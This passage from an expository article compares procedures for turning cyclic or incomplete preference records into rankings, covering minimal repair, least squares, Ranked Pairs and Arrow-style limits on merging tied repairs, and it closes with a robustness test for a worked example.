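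Aazami and Bray also prove that only powers of a comparison's strength meet three conditions on the penalty for overruling it. The penalty must change continuously with the strength and never fall as the strength rises, and changing the unit of all the strengths must not affect the ordering. These conditions don't determine p. In an earlier example, two cycles shared a comparison of strength 5, and each also contained a separate comparison of strength 3. The penalty is 5ᵖ for overruling the shared comparison and 2 × 3ᵖ for overruling the other two. The penalties are equal when p is about 1.36, so the analyst overrules the shared comparison below that value and the other two above it. In the running example, every positive p gives the ordering A, B, C.

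### One cycle under many procedures

The procedures described so far give these results for the running example:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimal repair, using strengths | A, B, C |
| Minimal repair, ignoring strengths | A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B |
| Pivot algorithm | One of the same three orders, at random |
| Ranked Pairs | A, B, C |
| Cancelling the cycle, using strengths | A, B, C |
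| Cancelling the cycle, ignoring strengths | No ranking |
| Sorting by total strength of wins | A, B, C |
| Sorting by total strength of losses | A, C, B |
| Least squares, equal weights | A, then B and C tied |
| Least squares, weighted by strength | A, B, C |
| Least squares, ignoring strengths | All tied |
| Smallest sum of absolute errors | Every order fits equally well |
| Adding implied comparisons first | All tied |
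| Utility functions that oppose no stated preference | All tied |
| Transitive core | No ranking |
| Fewest orderings that explain every choice | Two, such as A, B, C and C, A, B |
| Splitting A by what she turned down | A instead of B, then B, C, and A instead of C |

Most of the procedures that use the strengths put A first, but they differ on B and C. None of the procedures that ignore the strengths singles out a best option.

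An example with three options can understate how much the method matters. *Pairwise ranking* (Tran, 2011) compares HodgeRank, Saaty's eigenvector and the tropical eigenvector, which minimizes the largest single error. With three options, the methods always give the same scores, apart from scale. Tran proved that with four or more options, for any two of the methods and any two rankings, some set of comparisons makes one method produce the first ranking and the other produce the second, even if the rankings are exact opposites.

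The theorem shows only that such cases exist, but they don't require very inconsistent answers. In one of Tran's examples, HodgeRank and the eigenvector rank option 3 first and option 1 third, while the tropical eigenvector ranks option 1 first. The answers in that example have a consistency ratio of about 0.08, which passes Saaty's test. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (2020) gives a way to estimate how far apart the eigenvector and geometric mean results can be.

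### How many repairs tie

niplav generated every directed graph with up to five options, along with samples of larger graphs, and counted their minimal repairs without using strengths. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives these results:

| Options | Average number of minimal repairs | Graphs with a unique repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
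| 6 (sample) | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each new option, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit.

Much of this ambiguity comes from gaps and ties, not from cycles. In these graphs, a pair of options can have an arrow in either direction, no arrow, or arrows in both directions, which niplav uses for indifference. Three options therefore have 64 possible patterns, of which 18 have a unique repair. Of the other 46, two are cycles of strict preferences and 44 contain a gap or a tie. Among the eight patterns where the person strictly ranks every pair, the average falls to 1.5 repairs, and 75% have a unique repair. Both figures are the same for four options.

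Counting repairs is impractical for large records. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj, 2021) proposes two measures that don't require listing them all. The first is the share of the total strength that a best order keeps. In the running example, this is 12/15, or 80%. The second is the largest number of pairs on which two best orders disagree. For a three-way cycle without strengths, a best order keeps two of the three comparisons, and any two best orders disagree on two of the three pairs.

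The share of stated preferences that an order keeps doesn't show whether comparisons are missing. If someone has compared only A with B, three different orders of A, B and C keep 100% of what she said. The largest disagreement between any two of those orders, again two pairs, shows how much of the order her comparisons leave undecided.

### Keeping what was already consistent

To compare methods by how well they preserve local consistency, niplav defined a consistent part as a group of options that the person ranks completely, transitively and without ties, and that can't include any other option without losing this property. For each graph, niplav calculated the share of these parts that the repair kept, averaging over the minimal repairs if several tied.

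| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal repair | 99.5% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Least squares | 100% | 97.8% | 93.2% | 87.9% | 83.1% |

Least squares fell to 70.1% with ten options. The figures for six or more options come from samples, and the sample for minimal repair with seven options contained only 1,580 graphs.

Least squares has an advantage in this comparison because niplav counts a strict preference as kept even if the repair turns it into a tie. That is why it scores 100% with three options even though it ties everything in a three-way cycle. Both sets of figures are also somewhat inflated because the graphs may contain arrows from an option to itself. An option with such an arrow can't belong to a consistent part, which leaves fewer preferences to preserve. Without those arrows, the figure for minimal repair with three options would be 99.0%.

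### Why no short list keeps every part

A method that returns several orderings could try to keep each consistent part of a preference record in at least one of them. niplav proves that for some records this takes a very large number of orderings. In one such record, there are 3n options on n levels. The three options on each level form a cycle, and the person prefers every option to all those on lower levels.

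A consistent part can't contain all three options from a level, because they form a cycle. If it contained fewer than two, we could add another option from that level and the part would still be consistent. So every consistent part contains exactly two options from each level. There are three ways to choose them on each level, so there are 3ⁿ consistent parts.

An ordering can agree with at most two of the three comparisons on each level. It therefore keeps at most 2ⁿ parts, one for each way of choosing one of those two comparisons per level. To keep all 3ⁿ parts somewhere, a method has to return at least

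3ⁿ / 2ⁿ = (3/2)ⁿ orderings.

With 20 levels, or 60 options, there are at least 3,326 orderings. The number grows faster than any polynomial, so no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time.

Minimal repair keeps every part of this record in some ordering, but each of the n levels has three equally good repairs, so it returns 3ⁿ orderings, or about 3.5 billion for 60 options. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) deals with large numbers of best orders by letting the user specify how many to produce. A short description may also be enough, such as "any of the three repairs on each level", which covers all 3.5 billion orderings. niplav suspects that some records don't allow such a short description, but hasn't found such a record.

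### Merging the repairs that tie

The analyst could treat the tied repairs as votes and combine them into one ranking. niplav points out that results from voting theory then apply, including Arrow's theorem. The theorem concerns rules that take any list of orderings of three or more options, with at least two orderings in the list, and always return a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

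- **Unanimity.** If every ordering puts X above Y, so does the result.
- **Independence.** The result for X and Y depends only on how each ordering ranks X and Y.
- **No dictator.** No position in the list always decides the result, whatever the other orderings are.

The theorem doesn't directly cover tied repairs, because they don't come in every possible combination. But a short argument gives a similar result for any rule that treats all repairs alike and all options alike. Without strengths, the three-way cycle has the repairs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. By independence and equal treatment, the rule must handle all three splits the same way. Following the majority each time restores the original cycle, and following the minority reverses it, so the rule has to treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

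If someone has said only that she prefers A to B, her minimal repairs are the rankings A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Only two of the three put A above C, and only two put C above B, so the rule ties A with C and C with B. By transitivity, A and B must also tie. But all three repairs put A above B, so the rule violates unanimity.

The analyst can avoid the problem by dropping a requirement. The Borda count drops independence. It ties the three options in the cycle, and in the second case it ranks A first, C second and B third, although the person has never compared C with anything. An analyst who keeps only the rankings that all the repairs share drops completeness instead. Majority voting keeps independence but can produce cycles, even if the original record's only fault was missing comparisons. *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*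 (2026) proves that when the majority is taken over the completions of a partial order, a cycle of three options can involve only pairs that the partial order left unranked.

Strengths of preference can make merging unnecessary. In the running example, they leave the ranking A, B, C as the only minimal repair. They help only if they differ and share a unit, as one person's dollar amounts usually do. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds for strengths on separate scales, such as utilities for career and family that haven't been converted to a common unit. Strengths also don't supply missing preferences, so knowing how strongly someone prefers A to B doesn't determine where C belongs.

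### A test for a particular record

These results suggest a test that an analyst can apply to any record:

1. Run several procedures and collect every ranking they return, including those that tie.
2. Change the answers slightly and run the procedures again.
3. Keep the rankings of pairs on which all the results agree.
4. Ask the person about the remaining pairs, if they matter for her decision.

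Since each result is transitive, the rankings they share can't form a cycle.

The analyst has to try every way of breaking ties within a procedure to collect all the rankings it can produce. For example, *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) notes that when all strengths are equal, the result of Tideman's method depends on which comparisons it removes. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) counts an option as a winner if at least one way of breaking ties makes it win. The test here is stricter because it keeps only what holds under every way of breaking ties.

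For minimal repair, the analyst can check, without listing every best order, whether they all put X above Y. The analyst searches for the best of the orders that put Y above X. If that order overrules more than the overall best order does, every best order puts X above Y, which Madarasi calls a necessary precedence. Kawashima and Sukegawa's theorem about paths of arrows identifies some of these pairs without a search.

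The result also depends on which procedures the analyst includes, because one perverse procedure could eliminate all agreement. niplav's criteria can narrow the list, for example by requiring that a procedure leave a consistent ranking unchanged. Minimal repair always meets this criterion, but least squares may not when the preference strengths don't add up, as when it put B first for a person who preferred A to both B and C. Sometimes even reasonable methods produce rankings with nothing in common. In Apesteguia and Ballester's four menus, no two options come in the same order under all three methods applied earlier.

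Removing a few answers can change the result even when the record is very large. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Removing just two of 57,477 votes changed which chatbot came first. In both of the removed votes, the new leader had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

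Trying every small set of votes would take too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two scores. They then remove the most influential votes and fit the scores again, so every reversal they report is real. The method can still miss other reversals. When one person has answered only a few questions, an analyst can remove each answer in turn.

Suppose we add a fourth option, D, to the running example. The person prefers A to D by 6, B to D by 4 and C to D by 8. Six procedures give these results:

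| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimal repair, using strengths | A, B, C, D |
| Ranked Pairs | A, B, C, D |
| Least squares, using strengths | A, C, B, D |
| Minimal repair, ignoring strengths | A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; or C, A, B, D |
| Least squares, ignoring strengths | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Adding implied comparisons first | A, B and C tied, then D |

D comes last under every procedure. A comes first in every result that uses the strengths, so its first place is only as reliable as the strengths. The order of B and C depends on the procedure. Least squares puts C above B only because C beats D by more than B does, and without D, B and C would tie.

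If she answered the questions again and none of her strengths changed by more than half a point, no result in the table would change. If every strength could change by a full point, least squares might put C above A.

Removing an answer has a larger effect. Without A over B, minimal repair, Ranked Pairs and least squares all give B, C, A, D. Without B over C they all give C, A, B, D, and without C over A they all give A, B, C, D. So if she withdraws any one of these answers as a mistake, the three procedures agree on a complete order, but which order depends on the answer she withdraws.

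The analyst should therefore ask her about these three answers. If she confirms all three and trusts the strengths of preference she reported, the analyst can recommend A and leave B and C unranked.
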